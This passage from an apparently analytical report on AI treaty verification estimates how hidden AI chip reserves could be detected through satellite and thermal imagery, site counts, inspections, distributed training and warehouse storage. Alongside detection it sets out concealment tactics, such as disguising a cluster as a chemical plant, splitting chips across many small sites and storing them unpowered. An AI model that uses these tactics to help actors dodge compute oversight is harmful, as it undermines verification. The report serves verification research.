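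The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes automated detection as primarily conceptual for now and expresses doubt that analysts can find even very large data centers without some idea of where to look. Cost is part of the problem. The report puts commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so even at the lowest price, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million. A government with its own satellites could afford to search much more widely, especially if it ruled out empty land and concentrated on places near large power lines.

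### Two sites checked against announcements

Images have a stronger record when used to check claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' report tests this on two data centers that their owners had publicized.

Khazna, a large data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed soil and the outline of the site, which supports the claim. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. However, an image from April 3 shows a building with unfinished foundations, and later images suggest the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its schedule also slipped. Khazna had promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025, but by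 April 2025 it expected to finish only the first phase in December 2026.

The second site is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI built for about 200,000 chips. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken in spring 2025 from a small plane hired by critics showed 35. A good satellite image could have shown the same thing. After complaints, xAI removed the extra turbines, and an image from October shows 12. The estimate from the cooling equipment at Colossus was 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The estimate for one of the substations was more precise, because it was about as large as another that the local utility had rated at 150 MW. The utility later confirmed a similar capacity.

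Neither case involved a search. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, before Khazna announced it, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that identifies it as a data center. An inspector's best opportunity comes later, during the 18 to 30 months that a large data center usually takes from plan to opening. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the building will hold. After that, an inspector can get this information only from archived images.

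### Thermal satellites

Thermal infrared images might show how much heat a site is giving off, whereas a photograph shows how much it could remove. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called thermal imaging particularly promising for concealed data centers, but public sensors are too coarse for most buildings. Landsat's thermal sensor has 100-meter pixels, which its operators resample to a 30-meter grid, as *HeatCast* (2026) explains. *HeatMat* (2026) puts the sensor's accuracy at about 3 °C. NASA's MODIS sensor covers the Earth about once a day, but its pixels are even larger.

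| Sensor | Thermal pixel | How often it sees a place | Share of the image filled by a 2,000 m² building |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | About 1,000 m | About daily | 0.2 percent of one pixel |
| Landsat | 100 m | Every 16 days per satellite | 20 percent of one pixel |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Up to 20 times a day, but only if its operator builds a planned constellation | About 160 pixels |

Suppose running 10 MW of chips warms the roof and the equipment on it by an average of 10 °C. In a Landsat image, this raises the pixel's measured temperature by only 2 °C, which is less than the sensor's error. Comparing the building with its neighbors over many satellite passes would help, but a darker roof could produce the same difference.

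HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, can distinguish the parts of a site. A cooling tower fan like those in Omaha is wider than one of the satellite's pixels. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says that the company's images reveal when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. Its main example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the image shows heat from cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards, and distinguishes active sections from dormant ones (Lagonsin, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, 2026).

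These are a vendor's claims about its own product. SatVu also says its monitoring works regardless of weather, which can't be right for a thermal camera. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) notes that clouds absorb infrared radiation and make the surface beneath them look colder than it is. The Rockdale image was published before HotSat-2 was in orbit, so an earlier instrument must have taken it. SatVu has not compared the image with the mine's power records, and the site's purpose and location were already well known.

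There is little independent evidence on detecting data centers from thermal images. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to check whether a data center is running, but a drone needs access to the airspace, which a state hiding chips would refuse. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research. Nobody seems to have published a test in which analysts searched a large area for data centers with a high-resolution thermal satellite and counted their hits and false alarms.

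If someone does run that test, night images would probably be the best starting point, because roofs and pavement have lost much of the sun's heat by then. *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025), a study of city temperatures, says more generally that using day and night images together helps reveal anomalies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose looking for buildings whose temperature stays steady throughout the day. This would rule out offices and most shops but not factories that run around the clock.

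### Running, idle or absent chips

Ordinary satellite photographs can also show whether the cooling is on. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* page cites these smears as evidence that one building at a site in Virginia is operating. The site has 82 MW of IT power and an estimated 88,000 H100e, which makes it close in size to the hidden reserve.

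Stopped fans are harder to interpret, because the hall may be empty or may hold 100,000 switched-off chips. Even working sites typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of maintenance and idle time. An owner could also run the fans of an empty hall to appear to have more chips, or build more cooling than the declared chips need and explain the excess as room for growth.

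Images also don't show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think visual satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, since they all need cooling and backup power. This is one reason they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. Cryptocurrency mines give off as much heat per megawatt as AI data centers, although they often have simpler cooling and less backup power.

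### Heat released underground or into water

An owner could avoid the telltale row of chillers by putting the data center on the seabed, where seawater would cool it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100e, the same size as the running example. They estimate that it would draw 150 to 200 MW and occupy 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. A cable from the shore could easily supply the power.

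How much the sea warms depends mainly on the current:

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{c \times v \times w \times h}.$$

Here *P* is the heat released, *c* is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of water by one degree, *v* is the speed of the current, *w* is the width of the cluster, and *h* is the depth over which the water mixes. For 200 MW from a cluster 100 meters wide, with mixing over 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second limits the warming to 0.3 °C. Natural variation hides a change that small, and most coastal currents are faster. A site in calm water is easier to detect. In a lake with almost no current, 150 MW would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer if only the top 10 meters mixed.

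Satellites have tracked the warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers. That warm water is relatively easy to detect because the plant produces about 5,900 MW of power and releases the water at the surface from one point. The HotSat-2 satellite can't measure the true temperature of the sea, because doing so requires two infrared bands that its camera lacks.

Listening for the cluster might work better. Underwater transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so someone would still have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to see what was there.

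The need for repairs probably makes it impractical to hide a large AI data center under the sea. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Technicians on land can often fix such faults by reseating a cable. Under the sea, the owner would need a large stock of spare capacity or frequent visits by ship, which satellites could detect. Construction would also be conspicuous, since probably only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable. Microsoft's Project Natick, which used 240 kW, is the largest module with published power figures among those that Teague and colleagues list as fully submerged and deployed.

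Teague and colleagues think underground sites are a more likely choice, because staff can reach the servers and the owner can pass off the digging as mining. At the density of the 10 MW example, 100,000 H100e need 20,000 square meters of floor. With five-meter ceilings, the owner would have to remove at least 100,000 cubic meters of rock, which is a lot for a new tunnel but ordinary for a working mine.

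An owner who hides chips underground still has to get rid of their heat. Heat spreads only about ten meters into rock in a year, so the walls of a cavern can't absorb 156 MW for long. If the owner vents the heat as air 20 °C warmer than the intake air, the site must release about 6,500 cubic meters of air per second, and a thermal satellite might detect the warm metal and concrete around the vents. Scher and Thiergart also discuss geophysical sensing, which could detect signs of underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that an owner can suppress the signs these methods rely on, and they don't estimate the smallest site the methods could find.

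Waste heat from an underground site would be harder to detect if it were released into a river. A flow of only 3.7 cubic meters per second can carry away 156 MW if the water is warmed by 10 °C. Once mixed into a river carrying 100 cubic meters per second, that water would warm the river by less than 0.4 °C. Landsat couldn't measure such a small change, although a sharper thermal image might show the warm patch where the pipe comes out. Inspectors allowed near the river could compare water temperatures upstream and downstream.

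The owner might also sell the heat. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) cites designs that use data center heat to warm buildings and desalinate water. The temperature of this heat is fairly low, but *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models heat pumps that raise it enough to run equipment that captures carbon dioxide. In winter, a district heating network could spread 156 MW over tens of thousands of homes, and no single point would look unusual. In summer, the homes need little heat but the chips produce just as much, so the site would still need cooling towers or a river. A verifier could also compare the heat the network delivers with the fuel its boilers burn.

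Hiding a data center may not require burying or sinking it. Teague and colleagues think it is easier to disguise one as an ordinary industrial building, since trucks can deliver the servers and staff can come and go without arousing suspicion. A large chemical plant already has cooling towers, a substation and a constant plume of warm vapor, so five more towers there would attract far less attention than five beside a small building in a field.

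## Chips spread across many small sites

An owner who can't use a chemical plant to hide the reserve can split it across many small sites instead. Each of the 100 sites in the running example holds 1,000 chips in about 32 racks and draws 1.3 MW of IT power, so it needs no cooling tower and no substation of its own. However, the owner must staff, supply and conceal all 100 sites.

### How the signatures fade with size

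Koopmanschap and Barten trace what happens to the power and heat signatures as a site shrinks, at roughly 1 kW per chip.

| H100e at one site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a very large chiller plant | Heavy industry, other large data centers |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
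| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers | Ordinary shops and offices |

As sites shrink, detectability falls most between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e, where they no longer have cooling towers. Central chillers serve only 3 percent of the roughly six million US commercial buildings, but that is still about 180,000 buildings. At 100 H100e, the facility fits into a 12-meter container with two to six cooling units between the racks. Its condensers look like those of the packaged air conditioning on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

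Drones and aircraft can settle some doubtful cases because they take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, though their pictures still show only the exterior.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding them. If the owner is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure is based only on Clymer's classifier, and they admit that intelligence agencies may do better than public research and that they have not studied concealment in much depth. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion for 1,000 H100e seems fairly safe because it depends mainly on the kind of cooling a 1 MW building needs.

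The owner may not need sites that small. Scher and Thiergart worry about combinations of separate 5,000-chip clusters, and 20 of those would hold the whole reserve. Each would draw about 6.4 MW of IT power, and the sample for Clymer's classifier apparently had no sites in that range.

### How many places look the same

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), the usual source for data center counts, estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide exceed 0.1 MW and that only 335 to 1,325 of these exceed 10 MW, with 70 percent confidence in each range. For the largest sites, Pilz and Heim added up what the big technology companies report and checked the result against the industry's electricity use. Small sites are harder to count. One market research firm lists more than 8,500 data centers that rent out space, which would imply about 21,000 data centers in total if such sites make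 up 40 percent of them. Another list implies a total of only about 5,500. Pilz and Heim expect such lists to miss many company-run and Chinese sites.

Their count is also old. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, more than a third of the 45 GW that Pilz and Heim estimated for the whole industry in 2023. No comparable newer count seems to exist, but EIA's proposed survey allows a rough estimate for sites of at least 1 MW, the size that matters here. EIA expects about 1,400 responses from such sites. If the United States has a third of the world's data centers, as Pilz and Heim think, the world has roughly 4,200 of that size. This figure is probably low, since the survey won't reach every operator.

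Small chip sites can resemble other electricity customers as well as data centers. A site with 100 H100e has a load typical of a mid-size commercial customer, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the United States has millions of such customers.

The 100 sites could also be rented space in existing data centers, with 32 racks in each. Pilz and Heim give 20 MW as typical for a new data center, enough for about 16,000 H100s, and many operators rent out racks or whole floors. The verifier could then correctly identify every building as a data center from satellite images and still learn nothing about the chips. Scher and Thiergart cite this spare capacity when they argue for tracking chips instead of buildings. However, the landlord would know how much power the tenant uses and may know what the tenant has installed.

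### Screening 20,000 candidates

Suppose a verifier has a list of 20,000 candidate sites, in the middle of Pilz and Heim's range for data centers above 0.1 MW, and 100 of them hold the hidden chips. A screening method detects 90 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. (These rates are again assumptions, and they are generous for sites of 1,000 chips.) Then

$$\text{hidden sites flagged} = 0.90 \times 100 = 90,$$

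$$\text{innocent sites flagged} = 0.05 \times 19{,}900 = 995.$$

Inspectors would have to visit 1,085 flagged sites to find 90 hidden ones, or about one in 12. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, which took place 18 times a year. At that pace, 1,085 visits would take about 60 years. To make half of the flags correct, the verifier would have to cut the false positive rate from 5 percent to less than 0.5 percent.

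Smaller sites make false alarms a much bigger problem. If the owner spread the chips across 1,000 sites of 100 chips each, among a million ordinary commercial customers, the same method would flag 900 of the hidden sites and about 50,000 ordinary customers.

A verifier who only wants to know whether the other side is cheating needs to find just one hidden site. If inspectors pick from the 1,085 flagged sites at random, eight visits give them an even chance of finding at least one. Thirty-five visits give them a 95 percent chance, and would take two years at the pace of nuclear inspections. A state with hidden chips would presumably object to visits at the sites that hold them, but a pattern of objections would itself be informative.

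### More sites, more chances of exposure

Inspections are only one way for a site to come to light. A technician might talk, a landlord might wonder about the electricity bill, or a driver might remember delivering 16 tonnes of servers to a disused shop. If each of *n* sites has a chance *p* of exposure in a given year, and the sites are independent, the chance that at least one comes to light is

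$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

The table gives results for the running example's 100 sites, for 20 sites of 5,000 chips, and for 6,250 two-server sites that would each stay within Scher and colleagues' registration threshold.

| Yearly chance of exposure per site | 20 sites | 100 sites | 6,250 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Almost 100% |
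| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

The risk also builds up over time. If each of 100 sites has a 1 percent chance of exposure per year, the chance of at least one exposure within three years is 95 percent. Nobody has measured *p* for hidden AI chips, so the table only shows how good the owner's secrecy would have to be.

Splitting the reserve doesn't always increase the risk, because each row of the table keeps *p* fixed and a smaller site probably has a smaller *p*. If a site with 5,000 chips is five times as likely to be exposed as one with 1,000, then the chance that at least one site is exposed is almost the same for 20 large sites at 5 percent each (64 percent) as for 100 small ones at 1 percent each (63 percent). Splitting adds risk only when some sources of exposure don't shrink with the site. Every site has neighbors, an electricity account and an owner or landlord, however few chips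 it holds.

Maintenance also needs people. Rahman calculates that Meta's training run had about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, each site of 1,000 chips would have a failure roughly every two days, and the 100 sites together would have nearly 50 a day. A single data center with the same number of chips would have just as many failures, but its technicians could walk to them. An owner of scattered sites could send technicians by car, station some at every site, or leave broken chips switched off and buy spares.

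Rahman therefore considers programs that reward and protect whistleblowers highly effective against private evaders. He rates their effectiveness against states as low, because one government can't easily reach or protect insiders working for another. A government can also tell its police, utilities and inspectors to leave certain addresses alone, which lowers *p* at every site at once.

The formula assumes that each site is discovered independently. If one contractor wires all 100 sites, or one shell company signs all the leases, the sites are likely to be discovered together or not at all. That makes a first discovery less likely but more damaging. An owner who gives each site its own staff, landlord and supplier limits the damage from any one discovery, but has to trust many more people.

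*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers how inspectors who find one site might locate the others. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Inspectors could look for network connections to other sites, but the owner could route traffic through intermediaries and add misleading traffic. Payment records, keys, phones and chip serial numbers might be more useful. Inspectors would also need to act quickly. Rahman notes that some training methods continue when a site drops out, and he recommends that inspectors coordinate visits to all the suspected sites instead of visiting them one by one.

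### What hidden cryptocurrency mines reveal

Some figures on scattered computing come from hidden cryptocurrency mining. China banned mining in June 2021, and its reported share of the world's Bitcoin computing fell to practically zero in July and August. The share was back at 22.29 percent by September and stood at 21.11 percent in January 2022, second only to the United States, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The center lists small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity among the main ways miners hid from the authorities.

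The center's figures come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing and share the earnings. The pools can see where their members appear to connect from, but members can disguise this. In the figures, Germany had 3 percent of the total and Ireland had 2 percent, although the center knew of no significant mining in either country. The center also doubts that anyone could build so much hidden capacity within a month. More likely, many Chinese miners kept mining through the summer behind foreign connections and later felt safe enough to use local ones.

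China's share in January 2022 amounted to about 40 quintillion calculations per second. If we assume the machines used 50 joules per trillion calculations, they drew around 2,000 MW, nearly 13 times as much as the hidden data center in the running example. The mining has continued, and Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) relays a Reuters report that China again had 14 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining in late 2025. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) points out that public data don't show where in the country the machines are, though its industry sources keep naming Xinjiang.

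This is strong evidence that a large computing load can survive a national ban, but weaker evidence that nobody could find it, because local officials with surplus electricity and half-empty data centers may not have looked hard.

Malaysia has searched much harder for hidden Bitcoin mines. Bitcoin mining is legal there, but many miners steal their electricity by bypassing the meter. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes police using drones to detect unexpected heat over shops and abandoned houses, and sensors on the ground to detect irregular power use. Miners install heat shields and move from one empty building to the next. Some play recordings of birdsong to cover the noise of the machines, but neighbors have complained about the bird sounds.

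Malaysia's national utility detected 13,827 mining sites between 2020 and August 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) cites the deputy home minister's figures of 75,578 machines seized in 3,049 raids from 2022 to May 2026, or about 25 machines per raid. At an assumed 3 kW per machine, the average raid shut down 75 kW, which is less than the smallest site in Koopmanschap and Barten would draw. Together, the raids removed about 230 MW, more than the entire hidden reserve would draw.

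So a state that searches its own territory can find thousands of very small sites. But miners were still stealing power in May 2026, when a deputy minister put the yearly loss at 700 million ringgit (Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026)), and there is no count of the sites that the police have missed. Large sites weren't always found quickly either. Miners moved into a huge, mostly empty shopping mall in early 2022, and their machines were gone by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of the operation had spread widely.

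Some raids also show how sites are linked. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor arrested a manager and two technicians who allegedly ran four premises, and seized 71 machines, phones, keys and two vehicles (The Straits Times, *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency*, 2026). The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* reports that the utility keeps a database of owners and tenants it suspects of power theft, which helps it spot their next site. The government has also warned landlords that they may be held responsible for their tenants' actions, which gives landlords a reason to check.

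A hidden reserve of AI chips differs from Malaysia's mining operations in several ways, most of which help the reserve's owner. Malaysia's miners stole electricity, so the utility had a loss to trace and a strong motive to trace it. An owner who pays the electricity bill causes no such loss. The Malaysian police could also fly drones and break down doors, which a foreign verifier could not do. And an owner who can spend about $31 million on 1,000 chips can afford a much better disguise than someone running a few dozen mining machines in a shop.

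Anyone can also estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power from the rate at which it produces results. Cambridge could therefore tell that the machines were running somewhere, even when it was unsure where. There is no such public total for hidden AI chips, and the nearest substitute is a count of the chips that factories have made.

It helps the verifier that all 100 sites of a hidden reserve belong to one owner, who must at some point pay for them, supply them and, to use them as one machine, connect them. Separate groups of miners, by contrast, can operate without knowing of each other, so a raid on one group may reveal nothing about the others.

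### Training across distant sites

If scattered chips can't work together, their owner might have to gather them in one place for a large training run, and the bigger site would be easier to detect. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which takes far faster links than the internet provides. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites merge only the accumulated changes, in compressed form. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says that such methods cut the traffic between chips by a factor of a thousand or more.

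Rahman reports that the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. That is about half the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but only about 1/2,000 of a run of 10²⁷ operations. In another experiment, researchers used a method called Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center.

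Rahman simulated larger runs under much harsher conditions, with no more than 16 H100e at each site and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second. With up to two years to train, an evader could reach 10²⁵ operations with 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, about three times the cost at a single site. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. These figures are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number.

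The owner in the running example would have an easier task, with only 100 sites to coordinate, each with 1,000 chips and probably a fast fiber connection. The reserve would lose some efficiency, but it could very likely exceed the draft treaty's limits without moving any chips. One site could do so alone in 12 days. It is less clear whether 100 sites could train a frontier model, since no published run has come close to that size. Rahman considers later stages of development, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, easier to distribute than the initial training he simulated.

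Internet traffic would probably not reveal the sites. In Rahman's simulation, a site can join a run of more than 10²⁵ operations with less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of a US household. Most traffic is encrypted, and the owner can vary its timing and volume. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion for a single site, because the most distinctive traffic stays inside the building.

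In April 2026, MIRI proposed a change to the draft treaty's registration rule to make this kind of evasion harder. The rule's threshold of 16 H100e already applies to the combined total of small sites that train together, but inspectors who find one such site would have to prove that it trains with others. Older chips with a lot of memory for their speed made this loophole more attractive. Fifty NVIDIA A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (fast memory mounted beside the processor), compared with 1,280 for the H100s. More memory lets each site hold a larger model, which makes distributed training more efficient.

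The amended rule would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of this memory. MIRI estimates that an evader would then need five times as many sites and nearly twice as much money. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, gives the same factor of five but estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost only about 50 percent more. The number of sites may matter more than the cost. If the rule forced an evader to use 170 sites instead of 34, and each site had a 1 percent chance of exposure in a year, the chance of at least one exposure that year would rise from 29 to 82 percent.

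The original rule already covers sites of 1,000 chips, so the amendment affects only much smaller clusters. But a site with 16 H100s has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory and stays within both limits, so inspectors who found one would still have to prove that it was working with other sites.

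## Chips stored without power

A switched-off server draws no current, gives off no heat and exchanges no data, so it has none of the signatures that reveal a running cluster. Stored AI chips also emit nothing comparable to the radiation that instruments can detect from stored nuclear material at close range. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips don't look very distinctive. Even an inspector in the right warehouse would have to read the labels or open the boxes.

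### How much space the reserve takes up

Without packaging, the 12,500 servers in the running example would cover about 640 square meters, but servers don't normally travel that way. NVIDIA ships each DGX H100 in a cardboard box on its own pallet, with a total weight of 191 kilograms. The box is 0.97 meters high, 0.71 wide and 1.18 long, or 0.812 cubic meters, which gives

$$12{,}500 \times 0.812\ \text{m}^3 \approx 10{,}200\ \text{m}^3,$$

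$$12{,}500 \times 191\ \text{kg} \approx 2{,}400\ \text{tonnes}.$$

A 40-foot shipping container has floor space for 30 of these boxes. If they can be stacked two high, each container holds 60 boxes, with 480 chips worth $15 million in total, and the reserve fills about 210 containers. On warehouse racking four levels high, the whole reserve takes up 2,600 square meters of floor, and aisles roughly double that.

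Newer hardware is much more compact. NVIDIA's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 chips. NVIDIA lists its 16-bit speed as 288 quadrillion operations per second, or 291 H100e, so 344 racks would equal the reserve. Counted by 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does, 157 racks would be enough. The previous model, the GB300 NVL72, as sold by the server maker HPE, is 2.5 meters tall, 0.6 meters wide and 1.07 meters deep, and weighs about 1,500 kilograms with its coolant. The table assumes that the new rack is similar in size and weight.

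| For 100,000 H100e | DGX H100 servers | Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 12,500 | 344 |
| AI chips | 100,000 | About 24,800 |
| Mass | 2,400 tonnes, packed | 520 tonnes, without crates |
| Volume | 10,200 m³, packed | 550 m³, without crates |
| 40-foot containers | About 210 | Perhaps 20 to 30 |
| Warehouse floor, with aisles | About 5,200 m² | About 700 m² |

Large distribution centers often exceed 50,000 square meters. The older servers would take up about a tenth of that space, and the newer racks would fit into an area smaller than three tennis courts. The owner could also split the stock, since a batch of 1,000 H100s fills just over two containers, which could be kept in almost any freight yard.

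### What a store still gives away

*Deliveries.* Spread over three months, 210 truckloads come to two or three a day, which would not stand out at a busy warehouse. Satellite images can show how many trucks arrive but not what they carry. Freight records are more promising, because thousands of identical pallets weighing 191 kilograms each make an unusual pattern. The owner can avoid that pattern by repacking the servers, but this involves more people.

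A building holding $3 billion of chips needs guards, cameras and a good fence, but so do warehouses of medicines or phones. A state can also use a military depot, where guards attract no attention.

Stored chips need little climate control. Lenovo, which sells the GB300 rack, allows temperatures from −40 to 70 °C when the rack is switched off and its pipes still hold the pressurized nitrogen it shipped with. Once the pipes are filled with water or coolant, the lower limit rises to 5 or 10 °C. Lenovo also limits dust, humidity and gases that corrode copper and silver. If heating and drying the air takes an assumed 20 watts per square meter, the H100 store needs around 100 kW, less than a thousandth of what the chips would draw when running.

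A careful owner would switch the servers on now and then to test them. If each one runs for a day once a year, about 34 are on at any time and together draw 350 kW, similar to a mid-size commercial building. The newer racks are harder to test because they need liquid cooling, so the store would need pumps and pipes that an ordinary warehouse lacks.

A private owner would probably want to insure its stored chips, and an insurer would want to know what is stored and where. This creates a record outside the owner's control. It helps detect only companies' reserves, since a government can bear the risk itself.

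*Accounts.* A company's books should show equipment it has bought but not yet put to use, and an auditor may ask to see that equipment. Published accounts, however, usually combine it with unfinished buildings. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (卜, 2026), an article based on a Bloomberg column, puts the assets that AI companies own but have not yet put into service at nearly $350 billion. The example reserve would be less than 1 percent of that total.

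People who know about a stockpile are probably the most useful trace of it. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to provide information on hidden stockpiles, and whistleblower programs are one of only three methods that they rate very useful against other states at every cluster size they consider. They reason that even a tightly compartmentalized project involves many people. But a warehouse involves far fewer than a data center, because it needs no cooling technicians, network engineers or AI researchers. If each person who knows had a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk is 98 percent with 400 people but only 33 percent with 40 (both head counts are invented). The 40 would also include buyers and drivers whose work ended after the last delivery, and who may not know what was in the boxes.

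### How long servers keep

There seems to be no published study of how long AI servers last in storage. The chips have no moving parts and should keep for years if they stay dry. Other components are more vulnerable. Each NVIDIA DGX H100 has ten solid-state drives, which hold data as electric charge that slowly leaks away when the power is off. The owner would lose the installed software but could reinstall it. Small batteries run down, some capacitors deteriorate, and seals in a liquid-cooled rack can dry out. Corrosion is probably the worst threat in a damp building, because it can damage thousands of connectors at once.

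These problems would cause more failures when the owner switches the servers on. They seem unlikely to ruin the stock within a few years, and the owner can buy spares. Lenovo recommends that even ordinary customers keep spare trays equal to 2 percent of their order.

Repairs may be a bigger difficulty. HPE's three years of hardware support start at the date of purchase, so they expire even if the customer never uses the rack. Lenovo needs the rack's serial number to provide support. An owner who wants to stay hidden would have to do without the manufacturer's help or give the manufacturer a clue.

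### The cost of waiting

Stored chips lose value because newer ones do the same work for less money. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If the price of the stored chips falls in step, their value after *t* years is

$$V_t = \frac{V_0}{1.3^t}.$$

The reserve cost a little over $3 billion. It would lose about $700 million in value in the first year, or $2 million a day, and be worth $1.4 billion after three years.

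Recent chips suggest a faster decline. Four years after the H100 went on sale, NVIDIA's Rubin chip is four times as fast on 16-bit numbers and almost nine times as fast on 8-bit numbers. Speed per chip therefore grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, but speed per dollar grew more slowly because a Rubin chip costs more. NVIDIA projects a bigger gain in practice, with a quarter as many Rubin chips training the same model as its previous generation, but it chose the workload for that comparison. If the price of existing chips fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, the reserve would lose about $1.3 billion in the first year. Resale prices could fall more slowly than either estimate while chips are scarce.

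Chips in use would lose just as much value, but the company running them would earn money in the meantime. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, with 70 percent of the hours sold, 100,000 H100s would bring in $1.2 billion a year before electricity and other costs. Few companies would give that up to keep a secret stockpile. According to Wccftech, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doesn't want to buy too many chips of a single generation. 卜 writes that the big cloud companies usually buy servers only months before a data center opens, to avoid being left with obsolete chips that they can't power.

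A state may see the same loss quite differently. If it wants the option of breaking an agreement suddenly, $700 million a year is the price of keeping that option open. The sum is less than 0.1 percent of the US defense budget. And the reserve gets worse only in comparison with newer chips. Better training methods make it more capable in absolute terms. If computing needs keep falling by a factor of three each year, then after two years in storage 100,000 chips could train a model that would have needed 900,000 at the start. (The owner would need access to the improved methods, and an agreement that restricts research would slow them down.)

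A strict agreement might also preserve the value of stored chips. If it stopped the production of better chips, the stored ones would not become obsolete, and their black-market price could well rise. Falling value therefore deters companies from storing chips now, but it would do little to deter a state from keeping a hidden reserve in violation of such an agreement.

### Idle chips with innocent owners

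Legitimate buyers also store AI chips, so finding a warehouse full of them would not prove that anyone was hiding them. TechRadar reports that Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Microsoft had enough chips but too few "warm shells", or buildings with power ready for them.

Amazon has a similar problem. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relays an allegation that the company receives billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA racks every month, although some of its sites have no electricity for them. In *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, Sunil (2026) puts the idle stock at $5 billion, well above the cost of the example reserve. The mismatch may grow, since Morgan Stanley analysts cited by 卜 expect the power shortfall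 at US data centers to equal, by 2028, about a third of what the chips then on sale would need.

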